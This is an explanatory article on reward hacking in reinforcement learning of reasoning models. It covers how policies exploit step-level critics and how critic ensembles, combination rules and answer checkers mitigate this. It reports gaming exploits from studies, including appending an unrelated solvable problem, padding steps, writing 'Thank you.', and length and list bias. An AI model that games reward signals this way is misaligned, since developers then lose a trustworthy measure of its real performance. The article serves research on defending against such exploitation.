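# Critic ensembles, critic rotation and held-out critics as defenses against exploited blind spots

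## How a policy learns to exploit a step-level critic

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, a scoring procedure assigns them rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded outputs more probable. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out a solution step by step before answering.

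When a problem has a known answer, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the policy's answer with the known one. Many problems have no known answer, and faulty reasoning can still reach a correct answer, so developers also take rewards from a critic, a second model that reads the solution and judges it. Reward models, verifiers and LLM judges are all critics in this sense.

A blind spot is a kind of error that a critic reliably accepts as correct. If the policy happens to write a solution containing such an error, the solution earns the same reward as a good one, and the training algorithm makes similar solutions more likely. This can happen without the policy knowing anything about the critic or intending to deceive it. Overoptimization is continued training that raises the critic's score while true quality stalls or falls. Many papers call the resulting behavior reward hacking.

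A step-level critic, or process reward model (PRM), scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. Its appeal is that it can locate a mistake, where a check of the final answer only reveals that there was one. Developers can use its scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n solutions and the critic's favorite is kept, which leaves the policy itself unchanged. In reinforcement learning the scores change the policy, usually with a brake attached. The algorithm maximizes

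average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy before training, and the KL divergence measures how far the first distribution of outputs has moved from the second. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started.

### From step scores to one reward

A step-level critic returns a list of numbers, while best-of-n and many training algorithms need one number per solution. The minimum rule takes the lowest step score. The product rule multiplies the scores, which would give the probability of a flawless solution if each score were an independent probability that its step is correct. The average rule divides their sum by the number of steps. The rules can disagree completely, as three invented solutions show:

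| Solution | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, each scored 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 12 steps, each scored 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| 20 steps, 19 scored 0.98 and one 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.94 |

The minimum ranks the twelve-step solution first, and the product ranks the four-step solution first. The average ranks the twenty-step solution first, although the critic scored one of its steps as almost certainly wrong. A policy can therefore exploit the rule for combining step scores as well as the critic. Under the average, it can offset a bad step by adding easy ones, and under the product, it can raise its score by writing fewer steps.

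The difference may not show up in final-answer accuracy. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) compared the product with the geometric mean, which is the product corrected for length, on fixed pools of 32 solutions per problem. With a critic from the Qwen family, the two rules selected different solutions on 121 of 500 grade-school problems from GSM8K and on 216 of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. Yet both rules selected a correct answer on 447 of the GSM8K problems, and on MATH-500 the product did so on 372 problems and the geometric mean on 369.

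Zheng measured only selection, but the choice of rule also matters in training, where it can determine whether a run collapses. Standard reinforcement learning credits a reasoning step with the sum of the rewards that follow it, so every well-scored step adds to the total. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on about 8,000 competition problems with a step-level critic. With the sum, training collapsed at training step 25 because the policy had drifted away from solving the problem and toward preliminary "thinking" steps, which the critic scored highly. By training step 80, its average over five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With a reward that approximates the minimum instead, training remained stable for more than 200 steps and the best checkpoint averaged 49.3%.

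### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A policy's solutions fall into four kinds, and critic A accepts each kind at its own rate:

| Kind of solution | Share at the start | Accepted by critic A |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 90% |
| Visibly wrong | 37.9% | 5% |
| Wrong in a way only critic A misses | 2% | 99% |
| Wrong in a way every critic misses | 0.1% | 99% |

Each training round multiplies the share of a kind by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%.

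| After round | Correct | Visibly wrong | Only A misses | Every critic misses | Critic A's overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 37.9% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 58.0% |
| 2 | 95.8% | 0.2% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 91.7% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.4% | 90.7% |
| 20 | 80.9% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 0.9% | 91.7% |
| 36 | 48.0% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 94.7% |
| 60 | 8.6% | 0.0% | 87.1% | 4.4% | 98.2% |

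The first two rounds of training nearly eliminate the visibly wrong solutions, leaving mostly correct solutions and errors in the blind spots. Each round multiplies the ratio of these errors to correct solutions by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. The ratio starts at 2.1 to 60, or 0.035, and 0.035 × 1.1ⁿ first exceeds 1 at n = 36, so accepted errors outnumber correct solutions in round 36. Critic A's acceptance rate rises throughout, so anyone who watched only that rate would see steady progress.

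Halving the number of blind-spot errors at the start would delay the crossing by only about seven rounds. It matters more that critic A accepts these errors more often than it accepts correct work. If it accepted both at 99%, the errors would level off at 3.4% of solutions. This gap in acceptance rates is realistic, because critics do mark down correct solutions, especially on hard problems. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) scored solutions with a step-level critic and found that its scores tracked correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, but that many correct solutions received low scores on a harder set, DAPO-MATH-17k.

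With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective weights each solution by its starting probability times exp(reward/β). If the reward is the logarithm of the acceptance rate, n rounds of the example correspond exactly to β = 1/n. The KL divergence is 0.46 nats after round 2 and 1.56 nats after round 36. A penalty of the right strength would hold the policy where true accuracy peaks, but choosing that strength requires knowing where the peak is, which can't be determined from critic A's scores.

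### Proxy reward and gold reward

An experiment can show overoptimization only if it measures quality separately from the reward being optimized. Human judgments would work, but a study with many measurements would require too many of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the substitute that most later work has used. They replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they treated as the gold reward. They used this model to label which response scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller critics, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. A smaller critic's score served as the proxy reward. They then optimized a policy against the proxy reward and recorded the gold reward along the way.

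The gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves followed

- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength above. α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast exploitation reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. The KL divergence of best-of-n equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, so it doesn't need to be measured. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

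They also varied the KL penalty, which acted like early stopping. The policy stopped earlier along the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and the curve did not improve. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

All of these results concern whole responses to general written instructions, so applying them to step-level critics in mathematics is an extrapolation. The newer *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) comes somewhat closer, because its 1,000 prompts included code and mathematics. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to examine how much the proxy's training data matters. The achievable gain grew roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of labeled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. More labels therefore make a single critic safer to optimize against, but very slowly.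 When data is the limit, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, and in the paper's theoretical model, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence.

### Cases from mathematical reasoning

In VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues trained a policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several solutions to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They set the KL penalty to zero. As the proxy reward, they multiplied the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a step-level critic. They measured true quality with a program that checks final answers. When the product of the step scores was the only reward, it rose quickly during training while final-answer correctness stayed nearly flat.

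That curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from problems chosen because Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct still failed every attempt at them after a round of ordinary training. Correctness on those problems stayed near zero under every method the researchers compared. But when they trained only on the hard problems from the MATH dataset, the policy trained with the critic's reward scored 36.4% on MATH-500, compared with 20.0% for a policy rewarded for correct answers alone.

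Two other results from VeriGate make the case better. On the full MATH training set, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on the critic alone reached 14.2% on MATH-500 and 31.2% on GSM8K. The same policy trained on answer correctness reached 39.8% and 71.1%. (At 7 billion parameters the gap on both benchmarks was under one point, so the damage was not universal.) The researchers also scored solutions with Math-Shepherd, a critic that had played no part in training. They compared the critic-trained policy with one trained by their own method, which consults the critic only when every sampled solution is wrong:

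| Training method | Training critic's score | Math-Shepherd's score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's score as the only reward | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| Critic consulted only when all samples fail | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The two policies answered correctly at practically the same rate, but the one that scored far higher with the training critic scored far lower with the other critic. Its high-scoring wrong solutions tended to be long, with many steps and recurring stock words.

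*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports more specific exploits. The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was trained on 17,000 problems with 16 sampled solutions each. The critic was a 14-billion-parameter model that writes a verdict on each step and then one on the whole solution.

In the most blatant exploit, the policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve. This happened when the reward was the critic's final verdict and there were no rules on format. One problem asked how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The correct answer is 204. The policy answered 2.5, which was a walking speed, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and received the full reward of 1.0. Two versions of the critic were giving full reward to almost every response within 50 to 100 training steps, and the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 and the AIME competition problems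 fell to near zero.

The policy also exploited the averaging of step scores. The reward was 0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (final verdict), and the number of steps grew throughout training. The policy solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. Both solutions are correct, but the later one uses separate steps for remarks such as what the notation means. Padding directly adds little to the reward. If one step is marked wrong, having 39 steps instead of 19 adds about 0.01. But GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's spread, so when all 16 solutions get the same final verdict, a difference that small can determine the whole update.

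A third reward formula had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step in a K-step solution a reward of 1/K, so the policy learned to put its entire solution into a single step, worth a reward of 1.

Rahman and colleagues blocked the first exploit by requiring exactly one marked answer and nothing after it. With that rule in place and the final verdict as reward, a policy trained with the version of the critic that explains its verdicts averaged 47.4% over six benchmarks, against 43.9% for training on known answers. Evidently, not every run with a learned critic ends in exploitation. But in all of Cheng and colleagues' runs on critic reward alone, the policy eventually exploited the critic. The minimum rule delayed this to step 270, when the policy began writing "Thank you." or nothing at all. Their critic scored each step without seeing what came after it, so it gave a polite remark a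 high score, and a solution with no bad steps has a high minimum. Using known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable, although a later run that doubled the weight of the critic's reward collapsed anyway.

How soon a run fails varies widely with the critic. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a conventionally trained step-level critic collapsed in under 50 iterations. A failed run in *PAPO* (2026) left Qwen2.5-7B solving 2.4% of OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, after 1,000 steps on step-level reward alone. Its responses to the harder problems were two to three times as long and went off topic.

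Format rules like those in ScalePRM are effective, but someone has to notice an exploit before writing a rule against it. The appended matrix problem is easy to notice, but a subtle algebra error that a critic always accepts is harder to spot, and no format rule would catch it.

Other defenses do not depend on recognizing the exploit first. One is to train against an ensemble, which combines several critics' scores into one reward, so that an error one critic misses can still lower another's score. Another is to change the critic during training, either by rotating which critic supplies the reward or by retraining a critic on labeled outputs of the current policy. The third is to keep a held-out critic that never supplies reward and use its scores only to estimate what the training critics miss.

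## Combining the scores of several critics during training

An ensemble needs a rule that turns several critics' scores into one reward. If k critics give a solution the scores r₁ to r_k, the common rules are:

- mean: R = r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k
- worst case, or minimum: R = min(r₁, …, r_k)
- uncertainty-weighted: R = r̄ − λ × variance, where the variance is the average of (rᵢ − r̄)² and λ sets the size of the penalty

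The mean reduces the effect of errors that the critics make independently, but a solution that fools one critic badly enough can still earn a high mean. The minimum guards against any exploit that at least one critic catches. The uncertainty-weighted rule penalizes disagreement, so it also guards against exploits of a single critic, and it is more lenient than the minimum when one critic wrongly marks down a good solution. These invented scores use λ = 0.5:

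| Solution | Scores from five critics | Mean | Minimum | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, and all critics agree | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sound, but one critic raises a false alarm | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Wrong, and exploits one critic | 10, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.5 | −4.8 |
| Wrong, and exploits all critics | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

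The mean ranks the solution that exploits one critic above both sound solutions. The minimum ranks it below the sound solution that all critics like, but above the sound solution with the false alarm. Only the uncertainty-weighted rule ranks it below both sound solutions. Every rule gives the top rank to the solution that exploits all five critics.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) tried a variant that subtracts β standard deviations from the mean score instead of λ times the variance. The difference matters when a policy exploits a single critic. Suppose that five critics agree and the policy then raises one of their scores by Δ. The mean rises by 0.2Δ and the standard deviation by 0.4Δ, so with any β below 0.5 the policy gains from the exploit, and the gain grows without limit as Δ increases. The variance rises by 0.16Δ²,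 so its penalty eventually outweighs the gain for any positive λ. With λ = 0.5, the combined score peaks at Δ = 1.25 and drops below its original value when Δ exceeds 2.5. The disadvantage of the variance penalty is that the right λ depends on the units of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so developers have to choose λ anew for each set of critics.

The mean is less vulnerable when scores are bounded. If critics give probabilities between 0 and 1, as step-level critics usually do, one critic out of five can add at most 0.2 to the mean. In the earlier worked example, suppose critic B joins critic A and accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of the errors that only A misses. The acceptance rate averaged over both critics is then 90% for correct solutions and 52% for those errors, so the errors gradually disappear. Errors that both critics miss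 still become more common, but they start at 0.1% of solutions and don't outnumber the correct ones until round 68.

Now suppose a solution earns its reward only if both critics accept it, which is the minimum rule for yes-or-no verdicts. If the two verdicts on a given kind of solution are independent, correct solutions pass 81% of the time and shared errors pass 98% of the time. The ratio of shared errors to correct solutions grows by a factor of 1.21 per round instead of 1.1, and the shared errors take over in round 34. The stricter rule removes A's own blind spot sooner, but it also rejects more correct work, so the errors that neither critic detects grow faster.

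### Putting critics on the same scale

Combining scores from different critics makes sense only if the scores share a scale, and critics trained on preferences do not share one automatically. Their training data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better response. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that response y₂ beats response y₁ as

σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)),

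where x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding a constant C(x) to every score for a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged, so training does not determine C(x), and two critics can have different constants for the same prompt.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that a minimum or median across critics is meaningless when each critic's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Suppose critic A gives two solutions scores of 2 and 1, and critic B gives them 0 and 3. The minimums are 0 and 1, so the second solution wins. If B's constant were 10 higher, its scores would be 10 and 13 and its preferences would be the same, but the minimums would be A's scores, 2 and 1, and the first solution would win. The uncertainty-weighted rule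 also reverses its choice, because the shift raises the variance from 1 to 16 for the first solution and from 1 to 36 for the second. The mean favors the second solution either way, because the constant raises the mean of every solution to a prompt by the same amount, and best-of-n and GRPO only compare solutions to the same prompt.

There are two ways to fix the constant. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to the critic's training objective, proportional to the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the pair toward being centered on zero. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, subtracted the critic's score for a reference response to the same prompt. Both scores contain the constant, so it cancels. Their reward is

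R = Σ log σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y_ref)).

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that response y beats the reference according to critic i. If those judgments are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that y beats the reference according to every critic.

Wang and colleagues compared two responses. Two critics each prefer the first to the reference with probability 0.9, and they prefer the second with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores add up to the same total for both responses, so the second response's high score fully compensates for its low one. Their rule favors the first response by a factor of 1.8. It also limits what a policy can gain from one critic. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely under their rule. They tested the rule in dialogue, with one critic judging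 helpfulness and the other harmlessness. Critics that judge the same property are less likely to satisfy the independence assumption, and a shared blind spot violates it.

Step-level critics mostly avoid the problem of the constant because developers typically train them to classify individual steps as right or wrong, as *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes. Even so, a score of 0.8 can mean different things depending on which critic gave it. Developers often label a step by having a policy continue from it several times and counting how often the continuations reach the correct answer. The critic then learns that policy's chance of success, which is lower for a weaker policy. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates this source of error from the critic's own prediction error and reports that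 overestimation was worse on problems unlike the training data.

Published critics also combine step scores differently. In the comparison in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), most critics average the step scores, but EurusPRM takes the minimum. Critics that agree on every step can therefore still give the same solution very different scores.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put critics on a common scale by subtracting one constant from each critic's scores and dividing by another, with both constants estimated on data reserved for this purpose. They warned that this does not remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt. These offsets count as disagreement, so an uncertainty penalty can lower the reward of a solution that the critics actually judge alike.

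Normalizing the scores within each prompt removes these offsets. *GDPO* (2026) does this for GRPO with several rewards. Suppose two critics give yes-or-no verdicts on two solutions and both reject the first. The totals are 0 and 1 if one critic accepts the second solution, and 0 and 2 if both do. GRPO normalizes the totals, which gives −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases. GDPO normalizes each critic's scores before adding them, so approval from both critics gives −1.41 and +1.41. But normalization also magnifies trivial differences. A critic that scores all solutions between 0.90 and 0.91 gets as much influence as one whose scores run from 0.1 to 0.9.

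Some disagreement remains after any such correction. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) scored the same responses with ten reward models trained on the same data, and found a median variance above 3 on each of four prompt sets, including one on reasoning. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) made the same comparison using the difference between each model's scores for an accepted and a rejected response. Any constant that a model adds to all its scores cancels in that difference, but the results still varied between models.

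### Why the order of combination matters for step scores

With several step-level critics, developers have to combine scores across both critics and steps, and the order changes the result. Suppose two critics score a three-step solution:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Critic B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Average of the critics | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

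Taking each critic's minimum across the steps and then averaging gives 0.35. Averaging the critics at each step and then taking the minimum gives 0.6. The overall minimum is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the solution would pass only if the critics were averaged at each step first.

Both critics object to this solution, but to different steps. Either the solution contains two errors, each of which one critic missed, or at least one objection is a false alarm. Averaging the critics' scores at each step gives a low result only when they object to the same step. If critic B had given its 0.4 to step 3 instead, the result would have dropped from 0.6 to 0.35. Averaging each critic's lowest score gives 0.35 in both cases, because it doesn't matter which steps those scores came from.

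The difference grows with the number of critics. Suppose that five critics score a correct solution, and each gives 0.3 to a different step and 0.9 to all the others. The average of their minimums is 0.3, while averaging their scores at each step and then taking the minimum gives 0.78. But averaging at each step is just as lenient toward a real error if only one of the five critics catches it and scores it 0.3, because the result is also 0.78.

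The overall minimum catches that error, but it also passes on every false alarm. If a critic wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently at each step, it rejects 33% of correct 20-step solutions. With two such critics whose mistakes are independent of each other, the rule rejects 55% of these solutions, and with five it rejects 87%. Since each additional step is another chance for a false alarm, the rule also rewards the policy for writing fewer, longer steps.

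Experiments comparing rules for combining step scores have mostly used one critic at a time. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) tried the product, minimum, maximum and average in best-of-n selection. The average did slightly better than the minimum, and the maximum did poorly because one good step can't make up for an error elsewhere. The method still uses the minimum, on the grounds that a single error invalidates a proof. But the collapse of Cheng and colleagues' training run under summed step scores suggests that selection is a weak test of these rules.

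### The first experiment with language models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in language models. It followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy answering general instructions and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplying the gold reward. In one version of the critics' training data, the researchers flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

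All five critics started from the same pretrained model and were trained on identical data. They differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the layer that produces the score. The main experiments used critics with 44 million parameters.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the minimum and uncertainty-weighted rules did not lead to overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three produced a higher final gold reward than the average single critic, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

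Reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), run for 3,000 steps, was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single critic, preventing overoptimization took a penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced the final gold reward.

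The choice of rule also mattered more in PPO than in best-of-n. The following table shows how often the gold model preferred the ensemble's responses to those obtained with a single critic, using noisy labels and λ = 0.5:

| Critic size | Method | Mean | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
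| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

With the smallest critics, training on the mean score was hardly better than training on one critic, possibly because the policy moved toward responses that some critics overrated. When the 44-million-parameter critics were trained on noisy labels, the variance among their scores rose about 2.5-fold during PPO training on the mean, but only about 20% under an uncertainty penalty.

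The critic with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while some with lower losses did. A developer who picked a single critic by its validation loss could therefore have picked an exploitable one, which is a reason to use an ensemble instead.

The experiment's setup favored ensembles because its labels were synthetic and the noise consisted of random flips, which have no pattern for all the critics to learn. Human annotators also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring longer answers, and all the critics trained on their labels can learn these. Later results were less favorable. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preferences, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it and that the minimum did worse than other rules. Afrin and Shihab found no rule that selected better solutions to grade-school math problems than the plain mean did.

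### HERO: a reward model confined by an answer checker

Coste and colleagues did not test reasoning. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) did in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, but they combined only one learned critic with a program that checks final answers. The two have complementary weaknesses. On 750 solutions to problems whose answers are hard to check automatically, the best checking program accepted no wrong answers but recognized only 68% of the correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, recognized 92% of the correct answers at a lenient threshold but accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

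HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) uses the checker's verdict to set a narrow range for the reward and the reward model's score to set the position within it. Rejected solutions receive between −α and α, and accepted solutions between 1 − β and 1 + β. Within each range, the solution with the lowest reward-model score is at the bottom, the one with the highest is at the top, and the rest are spaced in proportion to their scores. With α = β = 0.05, a rejected solution gets at most 0.05 and an accepted one at least 0.95, so the policy cannot lift a rejected solution above an accepted one by inflating the reward model's score. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

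The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 problems at a time. Each cell below gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers, followed by average accuracy on two sets with answers that are hard to check, which GPT-4o graded:

| Training problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4% / 54.6% | 58.3% / 57.1% | 62.0% / 66.3% |
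| Hard to check | 55.1% / 53.7% | 47.4% / 54.2% | 56.8% / 56.5% |
| Mixed | 55.1% / 54.0% | 56.1% / 58.9% | 58.8% / 64.1% |

HERO scored highest in every row, but its lead was much smaller when the training problems were hard to check, which is where developers most need a learned critic. After training on those problems, it beat the reward model alone by only 1.7 points on the first group of benchmarks and the checker by 2.3 points on the second.

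Much of HERO's benefit comes from how it combines the signals. When the researchers trained on weighted sums of the checker's verdict and the reward model's score, the best result on the easily checked benchmarks was 58.7%, about the same as with the checker alone. On HardVerify-Math, a hard-to-check set, the best weighted sum reached 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for the checker alone and 73.2% for HERO. Without the extra weight on varied problems, HERO still scored 60.8% on the easily checked benchmarks and 69.4% on HardVerify-Math. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one made little difference, with HERO scoring 62.8% on the easily checked benchmarks and 71.4% on HardVerify-Math.

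The reward model was also exploitable when used alone. On hard-to-check training problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 training steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and nearly zero by step 150. The reward-model results in the table presumably come from checkpoints saved before such a collapse. On easily checked training problems, the same reward model's scores rose more slowly and accuracy stayed stable, so exploitation depended on the training problems as well as the critic.

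HERO's protection has a gap when the checker gives every sampled solution the same verdict. The rewards then differ only because of the reward model, and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards scales those differences back up to full size, however small α and β are. A solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning also gets a score in the accepted range. Because HERO requires known answers, it can't replace an ensemble of learned critics on problems whose answers are unknown.

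### The missing test with step-level critics

As of October 2026, no published controlled experiment appears to have compared one step-level critic with several as the reward for a reasoning policy. Such an experiment would need to vary the number of critics and the combination rule while keeping the policy, the problems and the independent measure of quality the same. The nearest work combines different kinds of reward. For example, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Posterior-GRPO, which makes the reward for reasoning about code depend on whether the code runs correctly.

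*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* uses an ensemble of step-level critics to choose which examples to train a critic on, based on the variance among the critics' scores. According to the paper, the critics can share one underlying model with a separate scoring layer for each, which takes less compute than running several full models. The same variance could serve as the penalty in the uncertainty-weighted rule, but choosing informative examples is easier than resisting a policy that is optimizing against the score.

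A single critic can also estimate its own uncertainty. If a policy reaches the correct answer in 3 of 4 attempts from one step and in 30 of 40 from another, an ordinary critic learns a target of 0.75 for both, although the second estimate is far more reliable. BetaPRM, the critic in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), instead predicts a Beta distribution over the chance of success, which gives both an estimate and its uncertainty. A developer could subtract that uncertainty from the reward without running a second critic. This would discourage the policy from writing steps with uncertain scores, but it would not correct an error that the critic accepts with high confidence. A second critic might catch that error.

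## Evidence that policies find errors every critic misses

A second critic helps only where it rejects something that the first one wrongly accepts. How often that happens depends on what makes the critics different. To vary this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text each copy read. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, again changing only the seed. This gave them 25 critics for each task at each of three model sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters).

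The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that stay consistent with the article. The critics for the first two tasks learned from human preferences, and those for the news summaries learned from pairs of texts labeled for whether one follows from the other. None of the tasks involves step-by-step reasoning, so the results apply to step-level critics only by analogy.

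The 25 critics performed almost equally well on validation data. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. They differed more once they were used for optimization. When one of these critics picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.21 points above an average summary. Critics from the same pretraining run scored those picks 1.96 points above average, and critics from other pretraining runs scored them 1.68 points above. Scoring with critics from a different pretraining seed therefore removed about a quarter of the apparent gain, while scoring with critics from the same seed removed less than half that much.

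### What five critics gained over one

The researchers built two types of ensemble, each with five critics. The critics in a pretraining ensemble came from different pretraining runs, while those in a fine-tuning ensemble shared one pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning. To measure quality, the researchers fine-tuned T5-XXL, a larger model, on the same data as the critics and counted how often it scored the optimized output higher than the original policy's output.

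In best-of-64 selection of Reddit summaries with 3-billion-parameter critics and the mean rule, the pretraining ensemble won 90% of these comparisons, the fine-tuning ensemble 87.3% and the average single critic 85.3%. In dialogue, with 32 samples, they won 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%. On the summaries, a single 770-million-parameter critic won 79.2%, an ensemble of five from different pretraining runs won 85.0%, and a single 3-billion-parameter critic did about as well as that ensemble. The combination rule mattered less, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

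Exploitation became visible under reinforcement learning, which moved the policy much farther from its starting point than best-of-n did. The table gives T5-XXL's average score for Reddit summaries after training at three KL penalty strengths. The ensembles used the mean rule.

| Critic size | Critics used | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | Single | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
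| 220 million | Fine-tuning ensemble | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| 220 million | Pretraining ensemble | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | Single | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million | Fine-tuning ensemble | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770 million | Pretraining ensemble | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | Single | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 3 billion | Fine-tuning ensemble | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| 3 billion | Pretraining ensemble | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

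With the smallest critics, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered quality whether the policy trained on one critic or five. With 770-million-parameter critics, quality kept improving only when the policy trained on the pretraining ensemble. With 3-billion-parameter critics, it kept improving in every setup.

That last result depends on the evaluator. T5-XXL had been trained on the same labels as the critics, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore added a second evaluator, PaLM 2 Large, which had never seen those labels. They prompted it to choose the better of two responses, showed it each pair in both orders, and took the majority of 16 answers. Ensembles still beat single critics under this evaluator. But policies trained by reinforcement learning with the 3-billion-parameter critics showed more exploitation than they had under T5-XXL, with win rates that fell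 as the policies moved away from their starting point.

### The exploits that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the outputs of policies trained with 770-million-parameter critics and found five exploits that the pretraining ensemble did not prevent.

In dialogue, about 8% of the replies in the labeled data were lists, but after training, about 50% of the policy's replies were. The share in the labeled data was the same among preferred and rejected replies, so a developer who compared the two groups would have found no sign that the critics would reward lists. When the researchers trained a policy on each of the five critics separately, three of the policies also reached about 50%, so a bias shared by most of the critics was evidently enough to shift their mean score in favor of lists.

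The Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the original post. Human raters had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but the policy went far beyond anything in the labeled data. These measurements come from the run with a KL penalty of 0.01, which has the highest T5-XXL score of any 770-million-parameter run in the table. Some of that score may reflect better summaries, but a reader could not tell from it that the policy had started padding them.

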